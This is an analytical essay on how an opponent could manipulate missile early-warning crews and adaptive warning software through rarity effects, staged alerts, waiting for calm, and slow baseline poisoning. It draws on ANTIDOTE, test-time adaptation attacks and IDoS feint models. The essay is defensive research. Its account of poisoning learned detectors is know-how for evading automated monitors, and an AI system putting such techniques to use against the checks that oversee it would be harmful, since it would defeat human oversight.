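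Rarity can also make people see threats that aren't there. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer, and they began to call more faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer. In a long calm, an analyst might begin to treat ordinary exercises as signs of attack. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares this with the rare-target effect and examines the role of feedback. Warning crews get one-sided feedback, because they soon learn when an alarm was false but have no real attacks to learn from.

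### Inserted test targets

Most attempts to reduce the rare-target effect have failed. Researchers have made observers wait before answering, split each display into two halves, and used eye trackers to show observers which parts they had not yet looked at. Having two people search together produced mixed results. In one series, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, and the only one that helped was a burst of displays in which targets were common and observers received feedback on their answers.

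Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered test targets among the ordinary displays. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 test displays and showed them the answers to those. Scattering the test displays worked as well as presenting them all together.

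In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Becker and colleagues varied how often each letter appeared in the tests. The more often a letter appeared there, the more the tests helped students find it in the ordinary displays. When the tests contained only Ts, students became no better at finding Os.

The third experiment, which tracked the eyes of 32 students, showed why tests helped. Students detected 75.6% of the real targets with tests and 68.0% without them. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, though they examined about as many items, so they were looking in better places. A fourth experiment suggested that tests work by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

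In missile warning, inserted tests keep the crew's working prior above the true rate of attack. This could protect against an opponent who waits for calm, because quiet years would no longer lead the crew to assume that nothing ever happens. But the second experiment shows how an opponent could get around the tests. If every simulated attack is a mass launch from known silos, the crew may be no better prepared for a few missiles from an unexpected direction. The defender should therefore vary the tests and keep them secret.

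Airports already insert false threats into X-ray images, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* says that short bursts of these images work as well as regular ones, but that the images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, screening with inserted test cases was no more accurate than having two people check each image. A second reader may also help, so the test cases could still have been useful. But a warning centre already has several people on duty, so tests might add less there than they did for students working alone.

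Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but the earlier bursts of frequent targets did raise them. A crew that has come to expect attacks could start a war over a false alarm, while an airport loses some time checking a few more suspicious bags.

Realistic tests are easier to create in missile warning than at an airport, because crews see processed data that a computer can imitate exactly. But simulated data can also be mistaken for a real attack. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system, and for several minutes the displays showed a large missile attack. A centre that inserted tests routinely would need a reliable way to tell commanders which attacks were simulated without telling the crew. It would also have to make sure that nobody dismissed a real attack as a test, a mistake that an opponent could exploit.

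### How people play inspection games

In laboratory inspection games, unlike in the experiments above, subjects face opponents who want them to fail, and experimenters can check whether people randomise as the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) analysed sessions with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another and half were inspectors. They played 30 rounds, with new partners drawn at random each round.

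A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points for each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, people steal half the time whatever the fine, and inspectors inspect 83% of the time (5/6) when the fine is low and 20% (5/25) when it is high. Rauhut presented the changes in the last column in 2006, in a preliminary analysis of the same experiment.

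| Behaviour | Predicted change when the fine rises | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | None | 21 percentage points lower |
| Inspection | 63 percentage points lower | 15 percentage points lower |

Inspectors inspected less often when the fine rose, as Tsebelis had argued, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicted. At the high fine they still inspected more than predicted, so theft was less profitable and people stole less. At the low fine they inspected too little, and people stole more than predicted. The thieves were therefore responding sensibly to the actual rate of inspection. An opponent who watches a defender's real level of readiness may do the same, even if neither side has calculated an equilibrium.

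Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce these results with simulated players who learned imperfectly, and with others who also chose partly at random. They concluded that people do both. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) also found that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Thirty rounds with money at stake did not bring them to the predicted rates, and nuclear states have had far fewer than thirty serious crises with one another. The equilibrium attack rate of 2% in the earlier example is therefore a poor forecast for any particular crisis, even if the payoffs are right.

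The experiments give more support to the advice to make readiness cheaper. In a later game with 200 people, Rauhut raised the inspectors' incentives to inspect, which in the theory has the same effect as lowering the cost of inspection. Theft fell, as predicted. Inspection also rose, contrary to the theory, so the policy changed the behavior of both sides.

Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines with bonuses in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014) and found that fines reduced violations. In theory, a bonus for people found complying should encourage violations, because it makes inspection more expensive. In the experiment, bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted. A state that rewards an opponent's restraint may therefore be less likely to encourage violations than the theory suggests.

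People in these games could learn about inspection from round to round. An opponent who can't see the defender's readiness has to infer it from other evidence, and a defender might hope that threatening severe punishment will suggest high readiness. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested a similar inference with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for charity. That person knew the penalty for being caught, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection, which another member had set between 25% and 85%.

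A taker who cared only about expected winnings would need to know the chance of detection. Being caught meant forfeiting the 1,500 points and paying the penalty, so with a penalty of 1,300, taking was worthwhile only if that chance was below about 54%. When people chose the penalties deliberately, higher penalties went with a higher chance of detection. But the potential takers did not expect this, and their average estimates of the chance were almost the same for every penalty. A defender that commits to a high level of readiness therefore can't rely on severe threats to make that level known.

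### Experiments that combine evidence and an opponent

In the alarm and search experiments, a computer decided when a target appeared and gained nothing if the subject missed it. In the inspection games, an inspector who paid to look learned for certain whether a theft had occurred. Neither design can show whether an opponent can learn how a person adjusts to uncertain warnings and then exploit it. The 2026 experiments are divided in the same way, since Becker's students had no opponent and Friehe's had no sensor.

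*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) treats the rare-target effect as a possible means of attack. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the lowest rate, so an attacker could benefit from attacking less often, as could a patient opponent in missile warning. But the experimenters fixed the rates in advance, so nobody had to discover the weakness or choose when to use it.

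The evidence on people who work with AI alerts is similarly incomplete. According to a medical research grant described by Grantome, AI aids for reading scans have helped less in practice than theory predicted. The researchers proposed to test whether this is partly because disease is rare. If it is, a better detector may improve a warning centre less than its accuracy in trials suggests, because the crew will still see mostly false alerts. But this hypothesis is about doctors reading scans, where no opponent is trying to mislead the software.

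A combined experiment would not be hard to design. One player would read a noisy display and could pay to get ready, while another could pay to stage alerts and would choose when to attack. Only some attackers would see how the defender had responded to earlier alerts. If they succeeded more often than the others, the difference would measure the value of learning the defender's adjustment rule. A third set of defenders would receive the same number of staged alerts at random times from a computer, which would separate the effect of a strategic opponent from ordinary warning fatigue. The main difficulty would be the rarity of attacks. If attacks came in one round out of a hundred, the experimenters would need 5,000 rounds to observe fifty, and attacks would still be far more frequent than any missile crew experiences.

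## Tests on software that adapts its baseline

A program that keeps updating its baseline of normal activity from recent data can grow less sensitive, much as a crew can tire of false alarms, and an opponent may be the source of that data. Computer security researchers have studied this weakness for about twenty years, mostly with network traffic. No comparable test on missile warning software is public, and it isn't clear whether any such system updates its baseline this way.

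### The public record on AI in missile warning

None of the public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describes a missile warning system that sets or adjusts its own prior. In the American system, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, software generates an alert when sensor data exceed preset thresholds, for example by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Analytical tools then compare the missile tracks with intelligence databases to check whether the alert is genuine. That step could use a prior, but Saltini and colleagues don't say that the software calculates a probability of attack.

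Accounts differ on how much AI the system already contains, partly because they define AI differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists, states that the United States combines data for early warning using "classic AI", which is software that follows rules people have written. According to the report, the United States is probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data.

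Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, or that anyone had fielded a truly self-learning system. Both accounts can be right if rule-based software doesn't count as AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls existing early-warning technology semi-automated and treats improvements from AI as a possibility. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the designs are secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no adaptive system exists.

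Plans to combine sensor data with intelligence come closer to an automated prior. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested software that fuses radar, video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports. The software should maintain a "continuously updated understanding" of space and missile threats, attach a confidence score to each alert, and show results within five seconds of receiving data. The unit also complains that existing tools have trouble keeping their threat models current.

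A confidence score that draws on intelligence reports would include a prior, even if the designers never stated one. If the software also revised its threat model from recent data, it would be an automated adjustment rule. But this is conjecture, because the Pentagon has only asked for the product, and the published request doesn't mention an assumed rate of attack.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that AI is entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens. A machine that made such predictions would be setting something close to a prior probability of attack. The article relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, which show what officials want more clearly than how any deployed system works.

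The Aerospace Corporation and Google are developing a proof of concept that uses a learned baseline to monitor the health of satellites, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*. It looks for departures from a satellite's expected behaviour instead of relying on fixed thresholds. The tool has no role in detecting missiles, but a similar one could affect missile warning, because NORAD once treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. If an opponent caused small outages for months and the tool came to accept them as normal, the crew might miss that sign.

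The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that an attacker could distort early-warning analysis by planting misleading examples in the training data, known as poisoning. The memo recommends simulated attacks on both the software and its operators, but reports no results from any. The experimental evidence comes from commercial and academic computer networks.

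### Moving a learned baseline a little at a time

Suppose a program counts each day how many of an opponent's missile vehicles are outside their bases. The average starts at 20, and the program raises an alarm when the count exceeds the average by more than 10. After each day without an alarm, it moves the average one-fiftieth of the way towards that day's count.

An opponent who keeps the count just below the alarm level raises the average by about 0.2 a day without any single day looking suspicious. After 150 days the average is 50, and the program accepts 59 vehicles as normal, though 31 would have set off an alarm at the start. The Germans' gradual jamming of British radar before the Channel breakout worked in a similar way.

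*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the weakness using traffic records from Abilene, an American research network. The detector in the study used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. It raised an alarm when network traffic departed too far from those patterns, and it relearned them at regular intervals.

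In experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues, an attacker who planned to flood one route through a network first added varying amounts of junk traffic to it, so that large swings there became part of the detector's baseline. Moderate amounts of junk made the later flood much more likely to escape detection. An attacker could begin with very little and add more each time the detector retrained, which they called a "boiling frog" attack. They also built a detector from statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values, and this poisoning had little effect on it.

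The variation in the junk traffic mattered as well as its volume. The irregular American flights of the early 1980s unsettled Soviet crews, but they could have made a detector like the one in *ANTIDOTE* less likely to raise an alarm, because they would have widened the range it classified as normal.

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can push a simpler detector, one that accepts anything within a fixed distance of a moving average. The vehicle counter is a one-dimensional version. They considered an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the data, while the rest stays centred on the original average. Each false data point pushes the average away by the same amount, but genuine data pull it back harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance when

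ν × distance = (1 − ν) × shift, which gives shift = distance × ν / (1 − ν)

The table applies this limit to the vehicle counter, with its starting average of 20 and its distance of 10.

| Share of data from the attacker | Average settles at | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5 | 30.5 |
| 20% | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 60 | 70 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The result is reassuring for the owner of a busy website, where an attacker sends a small part of the traffic, but not for a state watching another state's missile vehicles, because the opponent controls every vehicle and so supplies all the data. Robust statistics can't help that state, since a median, for example, resists false data only while more than half of the data are genuine.

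The defender can still slow the shift. If the program gave every recorded day equal weight and had 50 days on record when the opponent began, moving the average from 20 to 50 would take about 950 days instead of 150, because each new day would count for less. But the program would be just as slow to accept an innocent change, such as the opening of a new base, and would raise false alarms in the meantime.

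### Models that go on learning in use

Newer image-recognition systems can adjust themselves after training, a technique called test-time adaptation. For instance, a model trained on clear photographs might change its internal settings when it receives foggy ones. The new images are unlabeled, so the model adjusts using their general statistics or its own predictions. An attacker who submits some of the images can therefore influence how the model classifies everyone else's.

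Early tests made adaptive models look very easy to attack. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that these tests had given attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to other users' images. They designed attacks that didn't need such access and compared them with the existing methods. They found that adaptive models were more robust than researchers had believed, though an attacker could still damage them.

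Hoang, Vo and Do described a simpler attack in *R.I.P.* in late 2024. Their attacker keeps submitting genuine images that the model gets wrong, without altering any images or knowing the model's internal settings. The model treats its wrong answers as correct and learns from them, so its errors grow.

This is closer to what a state could do with military exercises, because it only requires repeating selected real activities. But the state would have to find out which activities the other side's software misclassified, and a warning centre doesn't publish its software's outputs. The state could try to infer them from which alerts led the other side to disperse aircraft or change its radio traffic. Like the uninformed attackers in Galinkin and colleagues' network game, it would probably need practice first. Both experiments on image models measured the share of pictures that a model classified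 correctly, which is weak evidence of whether it would miss one rare and important event.

### Estimating the attack rate from unlabelled alarms

A program could try to estimate the prior from recent alarms. Statisticians have methods for a related problem, in which the mix of cases changes after a classifier has been trained. For example, a clinic might train an influenza classifier on summer patients, few of whom have the disease. In winter, the clinic can estimate the new share of infected patients from the classifier's results, without confirming any diagnoses.

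Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker set out a widely used procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002):

1. Start with the old mix as the prior.
2. Calculate the posterior for each recent case.
3. Take the average of these posteriors as the new prior.
4. Repeat until the prior stops changing.

The procedure relies on the fact that, with a correct model, the average posterior equals the prior. For a detector that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", it leads to the same answer as a simple formula:

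estimated attack rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the formula gives a negative number, the estimate is zero. The method works for influenza because the test detects infected patients about as well in January as in July, and because the virus doesn't spread in response to the clinic's estimate. An opponent can violate both conditions by changing its attacks to make them harder or easier to detect, and by adjusting how often it attacks in response to the defender's estimate.

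The invented missile detector has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the opponent stages a convincing alert on one day in a hundred, the alarm rate rises to about 1.09%, and the formula estimates the attack rate at 1%. The program treats the extra alarms as extra attacks because it has no way to represent peaceful days that look like attacks. It would then give the next alarm a 91% chance of being real. If the true attack rate were 1 in 10,000 a day, the correct figure would be 0.9%.

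Staged alerts would therefore make this program greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm signals an attack, whereas they make a tired crew less responsive. An opponent who wanted to dull the program's response would do better to cancel missile tests and avoid anything else that might set off an alarm. After 1,000 days without an alarm, the formula gives a negative attack rate and the program sets its prior to zero. No later alarm could then raise the posterior above zero, however strong the evidence. Even if the opponent did nothing, 1,000 peaceful days would pass without a false alarm about 37% of the time. The designers could set a minimum for the estimate, but in quiet times that minimum would be the prior, and they would have chosen it by judgement.

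Random variation would also make it impossible to tell from the number of alarms whether an attack had occurred. At an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 a day, the detector should raise about ten false alarms and one true one in 27 years, but the number of false alarms would typically vary by about three either way.

Even a perfect estimate of the past year's attack rate wouldn't protect a defender from an opponent who waits for a quiet period before attacking. The estimate would be accurate for that year, but the opponent would choose when to attack next based on it.

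### Feints that use up analysts' attention

An opponent may overload the people who check the software's alerts instead of manipulating the software itself. In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) model an attacker who hides real attacks in a stream of feints. In an example from their later work, an attacker keeps the operators of a nuclear power plant busy with repeated failed logins to a database while slowly changing the reactor's temperature.

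Attacks in the model arrive at random intervals, and each has a fixed chance of being a feint. Every attack triggers an alert with a label, such as its location, that doesn't reveal whether the attack is real. An operator examines one alert at a time and classifies it as a feint, a real attack or unknown. The operator is more likely to be right with more time, but each new alert interrupts work on the last one.

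As a remedy, Huang and Zhu propose highlighting only alerts at a regular interval, for example every second or third one, and making the others inconspicuous. The operator then has more time for each highlighted alert, while the software marks the rest as unknown. In their simulations, risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored some alerts.

Suppose alerts arrive once a minute, and an operator recognises a real attack 20% of the time after one minute, 50% after two, 90% after three and 95% after six. Real attacks are mixed randomly with the feints.

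| Alerts highlighted | Time for each | Real attacks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 minute | 20% |
| Every second | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Every third | 3 minutes | 30% |
| Every sixth | 6 minutes | 16% |

Regular highlighting also has a weakness in this invented example. An attacker who knows that the operator sees every third alert can put the real attack in one of the other two places and never be caught. Choosing the highlighted alerts at random would prevent this, for the same reason that a random threshold is harder to evade than a known one.

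*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) replaced the regular pattern with software that uses the results of the operator's earlier inspections to learn which labels to play down. The simulated operator also had a level of expertise and a response to stress. The system reduced the risk from feints by up to 20% compared with the default way of handling alerts, and it remained effective despite large changes in costs and attack frequency. The most destructive campaigns cost the attacker more than it could bear. When feints were expensive, the attacker's best strategy was what the paper calls a "half-truth" attack.

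A gain of at most 20% is modest, and comes from simulated operators whose behaviour follows formulas from psychology. An attacker could also target the software, because it is another adjustment rule. The attacker might send harmless alerts with a certain label until the software learned to give that label less weight, and then make the real attack carry the same label.

American missile warning centres averaged less than one missile display conference a day around 1980, so volume alone is unlikely to cause fatigue there. But an opponent could overload them for a few minutes during a crisis with simultaneous decoys, drones and cyberattacks. Ignoring two alerts in three would be a poor remedy then, because a missed missile can do far more damage than most network intrusions.

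### Thresholds that change on a timetable

A defender can vary a threshold over time without learning anything from the attacker. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) compared fixed and changing thresholds for a city's water network. An attacker who falsifies pressure readings does more damage when people are using more water. As in Laszka and colleagues' traffic model, earlier detection brings more false alarms, and the defender sets its thresholds before the attacker acts.

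Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the best defence over one day against an attacker who knows the thresholds and starts the attack at whichever hour will do the most damage before detection. They set the cost of investigating a false alarm at 8 and the cost of changing the threshold at 10.

| | Fixed threshold | Changing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 83 | 100 |
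| Total loss | 182 | 139 |

The changing threshold cut the total loss by 24%. The detector was very insensitive for the first eleven hours, when demand was low, and very sensitive from the twelfth hour to the fifteenth. The defender spent slightly more on false alarms and threshold changes combined, but prevented much more damage. The advantage shrank as the cost per change rose, and disappeared at a cost of 45.

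Ghafouri and colleagues call these thresholds adaptive, although the defender fixes their timetable in advance. The timetable depends on the city's demand for water, so the attacker gains nothing by staging alerts or waiting for calm. The study therefore supports varying a threshold with something the attacker can't influence, but not adjusting it to recent alarms.

Some military conditions fit this description. A navy knows in advance when most of its ships will be in port, as at Pearl Harbor, and can plan to watch more closely on those days. Political tension does not fit, because an opponent can raise or lower it at will. If a timetable made the detector more sensitive in every crisis, the opponent could choose when that happened.

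The attacker in this study is certain to attack at some hour of the day, so the thresholds can limit the damage but not deter the attack. After a false alarm, the defender only has to investigate. The comparison is useful for decisions about extra crews or dispersed aircraft, but of very little use for deciding when to launch a missile.

### Few events, expensive fakes and no real attacks

A network attacker can easily send thousands of false messages, but a state that wants to shift what an infrared satellite system treats as normal has to launch real rockets. Each launch uses up a missile and shows others how it performs. If a program gave each new launch a weight of one-fiftieth, as the vehicle counter does with each day, moving its baseline by three times the alarm distance would take 150 launches, or fifteen years at ten launches a year.

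Because launches are scarce, a program that gives each event so little weight will also take years to detect a genuine change, such as a new type of missile. If the designers raise the weight to one-tenth so that the program learns faster, the opponent needs only 30 launches, or three years.

Strategic warning depends on evidence such as vehicle movements, radio traffic and threatening speeches, which are much easier to fake than launches. Gradual poisoning is therefore more dangerous to software that estimates whether an attack is coming than to software that recognises a rocket in flight. The KGB's RYaN programme collected such easily faked evidence in the 1980s. An adaptive version would have had an additional weakness, since an opponent could have shifted the programme's baseline without ever seeing its list of signs.

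Missile warning centres also lack real attacks to learn from. A company usually discovers some of the intrusions its software missed and can measure how well the software is working, but a warning centre has no such check on whether an updated program would still detect an attack.

Simulated attacks could fill part of this gap. The defender would run a fixed set of them through the program after every update. A simulated surge of 45 vehicles would set off the vehicle counter's alarm at the start but not after about 75 days, halfway through the opponent's campaign. The defender would then know that the program had become less sensitive, but it would need more than the vehicle counts to decide whether the opponent had changed its routine for ordinary reasons or to hide an attack.

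## Adjustment rules an opponent can anticipate, compared

Every defender has an adjustment rule, because leaving the assumed rate of attack unchanged is also a rule. The defender can only choose how much an opponent gains by working out the rule. No trial of such rules in missile warning is public, so comparing them depends mostly on arithmetic and cases from conventional war.

### One defender, three manipulations

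In an invented example, a defender sets its assumed rate of attack per warning instead of per day. Before examining a warning's details, it assumes that 1 warning in 10 is real, or odds of 1 to 9. It then checks evidence such as whether a second sensor confirms the track, and disperses its aircraft if the posterior probability that the warning is real reaches 50%. It can call the aircraft back later. Since 50% means odds of 1 to 1, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio, or strength, of at least 9. Each of the three manipulations changes this required strength.

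Staged alerts work if the defender sets its prior by counting outcomes, starting as if one of ten earlier warnings had been real. After n false alerts the odds are 1 to (9 + n), so the required strength of evidence is 9 + n. Evidence of strength 20 is enough after eleven false alerts but not after twelve. Counting is a good method when all the warnings come from one unchanging source, such as a worn component, but here the opponent chose to cause the twelve false alerts and also chooses what comes next.

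Waiting works for the opponent if the defender halves the assumed odds of an attack after each quiet month. The strength of evidence the defender requires rises to 18 after one month, 36 after two and 576 after six. Evidence of strength 20 is therefore no longer enough after two months, even though the opponent has not staged anything.

If the defender multiplies the odds of attack by 10 when tension is high, an adversary can trigger the increase by feigning a crisis. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, a prior of about 53%, and the required strength of evidence falls to 0.9. Evidence of strength 1, which is uninformative by definition, is then enough to send the aircraft out.

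If the defender always keeps the prior between 5% and 25%, the prior odds stay between 1 to 19 and 1 to 3.

| Required strength of evidence | Without limits | With floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 9 |
| After twelve staged alerts | 21 | 19 |
| After six quiet months | 576 | 19 |
| During a feigned crisis | 0.9 | 3 |

Evidence of strength 20 is now always enough, and an uninformative reading is never enough. But the limits do harm when attack really has become less or more likely. How much harm they do depends on the evidence the defender usually gets. Suppose this evidence comes in four grades.

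| Evidence | Strength | Share of real attacks | Share of false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 40% | 2% |
| Moderate | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| Uninformative | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Reassuring | 0.16 | 10% | 63% |

With the limits in place, the defender disperses only on strong evidence. If six quiet months have lowered the odds of attack to 1 to 576, then on average one warning in 577 is real. Over those 577 warnings, the floor causes about 12 needless dispersals and gives the defender a 40% chance of being ready for the one attack. Without the floor, the defender would never disperse and would certainly be caught. The defender's 50% threshold treats a needless dispersal as equal in harm to a missed attack, and by that standard the floor does more harm than good here. The floor is worth having only if the calm may be deceptive, or if the threshold was too high for a step as harmless as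 dispersal.

The ceiling has the opposite drawback. In a genuine crisis with odds of 10 to 9, ten of 19 warnings are real. A defender without a ceiling would be ready for nine of the ten attacks and would disperse needlessly about three times. A defender with one would miss five more attacks but avoid nearly all the needless dispersals. If the crisis is feigned and all 19 warnings are false, the defender without a ceiling disperses seven times, and the defender with one hardly ever does. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the ceiling reduces the average number of mistakes when more than about 22% of crises are feigned. A defender who knew the share of feigned crises could do better still with a smaller multiplier, but no defender knows that share.

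### A fixed prior or a bounded one

The defender could also keep its prior at 10% whatever happens. The required strength would stay at 9, and none of the three manipulations would achieve anything. Crews could learn the rule easily, and inspectors could easily check whether crews followed it.

A fixed prior fails when a crisis is real. If the true odds of attack have risen to 10 to 9, evidence of strength 8 means a 90% chance of attack, but a defender who keeps the old prior calculates 47% and does nothing. The defender could still review the prior once a year, using evidence that changes slowly, such as the size of the opponent's arsenal and what its leaders could gain from war. Roger Merrick's estimate of May 1973 depended on Sadat's incentives in much this way. But a yearly review would miss most crises, which last weeks. Commanders who think war is near will probably also act on weaker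 evidence whatever the official figure is, so the adjustment would continue where nobody could inspect it.

A bounded rule lets the defender respond to a real crisis while limiting how far an opponent can push it. In the example, the required strength can vary by a factor of about six. The limits are a matter of judgement, and an opponent that knows them can operate between them. If it can disguise an attack so that the evidence has a strength of only 15, that evidence would alert the defender at the start but not after seven staged alerts, when the required strength is 16. The limits don't prevent this, but they force the opponent to disguise the attack as well as stage the alerts. Against the unlimited rule, it could make any evidence insufficient just by waiting longer. Minimax over a stated range of priors is at least a consistent method for choosing the limits.

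A limit also fails if a leader under pressure can lift it in an emergency, because faking a crisis then works as well as it would with no limit. One safeguard is to delay any change to the limit by several weeks, which is a form of commitment. However, the defender would also be stuck for those weeks with a limit that turned out to be too low.

One pair of limits won't suit every decision. For protective steps, the floor is more important because it keeps the defender responsive after a long calm, and a high ceiling does little harm if unnecessary steps have little downside. For a nuclear launch, the ceiling is more important. The strictest ceiling would never let tension raise the prior used for a launch, so that a crisis could not substitute for a missing sensor, as Blair feared it might at NORAD. A launch rule doesn't need a floor if enough weapons would survive an attack for the defender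 to retaliate later.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

The feigned crisis in the example succeeds because the defender multiplies the odds by 10 for any tension, whether it comes from a speech or from warheads leaving storage. A better rule would account for how often an opponent who isn't planning an attack would deliberately produce the same sign.

Suppose a threatening speech precedes 80% of attacks and occurs in 8% of ordinary peaceful periods, so its strength is 10. If the opponent also has a 50% chance of bluffing with such a speech, one will occur in 54% of peaceful periods, and the strength drops to 1.5. Moving warheads out of storage might start with the same figures, but the opponent might have only a 2% chance of bluffing this way because it is expensive and risks an accident, so its strength would be about 8. A speech would lower the required strength of later sensor evidence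 from 9 to about 6, while moving the warheads would lower it to 1.1, or only to 3 with the ceiling.

Reassuring signs need the same treatment, and a quiet month is the easiest one for an opponent to produce. Suppose an opponent preparing an attack stays quiet in 95% of months and a peaceful opponent does so in 99%. Each quiet month should then reduce the odds of attack by about 4%, not by half, and six quiet months would raise the required strength from 9 to only 11.5. By the same reasoning, Russia's announcement of a withdrawal in February 2022 deserved very little weight, and Egypt's release of reservists in October 1973 deserved only slightly more.

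An attacker who knows which signs the defender trusts can plan an attack that doesn't produce them. Copple gives an example from 1973. Egypt had adopted Soviet military doctrine, which called for heavy bombing of enemy airfields at the start of a war, so Zeira had his intelligence officers watch Egyptian airfields for preparations. Those preparations would have been hard to fake. But Egypt had concluded that it would lose too many aircraft to Israeli air defences, so it planned to open with a ground attack across the canal instead.

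The defender can reduce this danger by raising the prior when it sees expensive preparations, and lowering it in their absence only if an attack would be impossible without them. An army, for example, can't cross a canal without bridging equipment. Missiles on permanent alert need few such preparations, so this rule probably protects missile warning better against feigned crises than against waiting. A feigned crisis can still mislead the defender, because states sometimes go to great expense to bluff. In 1969, the United States sent up nuclear-armed bombers without intending to attack the Soviet Union.

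### Keeping the rule secret

An opponent who doesn't know the rule can't calculate that twelve staged alerts or two quiet months are enough. They may stage too few alerts to have an effect, or so many that the defender notices the deception. The uninformed attackers in Galinkin and colleagues' network game did badly for much the same reason.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the rule. A mistake as large as halving the odds every quiet month could go unnoticed for years if only the rule's designers and users saw it, and calm years would give them no reason to doubt it. Secrecy can also keep information from the defender's own side. Before Pearl Harbor, according to Copple, commanders had orders to share intelligence with as few people as possible. The US Navy's war warning of 27 November 1941 did not reach army intelligence in Hawaii, and the navy also did not tell the army that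 Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. With that information, the army would have known that sabotage, which it was guarding against, was not the most likely danger.

The usual answer comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. A warning service could likewise let outside experts examine the form of its rule and the process for changing it, while hiding the current prior and the list of signs. It could replace a leaked list much faster than a leaked method. The comparison isn't exact, because using a cipher key reveals nothing about it, whereas a defender reveals something about its prior whenever it disperses aircraft or stands down. The KGB also failed to keep RYaN's list of signs from Gordievsky. Secrecy can therefore slow an opponent down, but the rule should still be safe if the opponent learns it.

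It can also weaken deterrence, because a commitment to readiness deters only an opponent who knows about it.

### Readiness chosen at random

Suppose the defender also disperses its aircraft on one day in ten, chosen at random. An opponent who has waited six months still has a 10% chance of finding them dispersed, however much the calm has lowered the defender's prior, because the opponent can't influence the draw. Random thresholds have a similar advantage, but they take effect only when a warning comes in.

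When a defender raises its readiness at random, aircraft leave their bases for no visible reason, and the other side's warning service may take this for preparation for an attack. Repeated false alerts could make the other side readier to strike or dull its response. Even announced and familiar exercises bring complaints. *Полянский* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), cited several European exercises in October as evidence that Europe was preparing for war. He had already said that Steadfast Noon, NATO's nuclear exercise, forced Russia to prepare a military response. His speech is weak evidence of what Russian warning officers believe, since he had political reasons to make the charge. But if Russian officials can present a familiar exercise as a threat, they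 could more easily do the same with unexplained alerts on random days.

The defender can limit the problem by randomising only steps that bring no weapon closer to use, such as putting extra staff on radar duty or having a second team check every warning. These steps are harder to see, so the defender would have to tell the opponent about them to deter it. It could announce how many days of higher readiness it plans each year, but not the dates. A few states might not believe the announcement, but they could compare it with what they observed over several years.

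As with any commitment to readiness, leaders will be tempted to drop the random days after a few quiet years. A legal minimum or an outside audit would make that harder.

### Reversible answers to doubtful warnings

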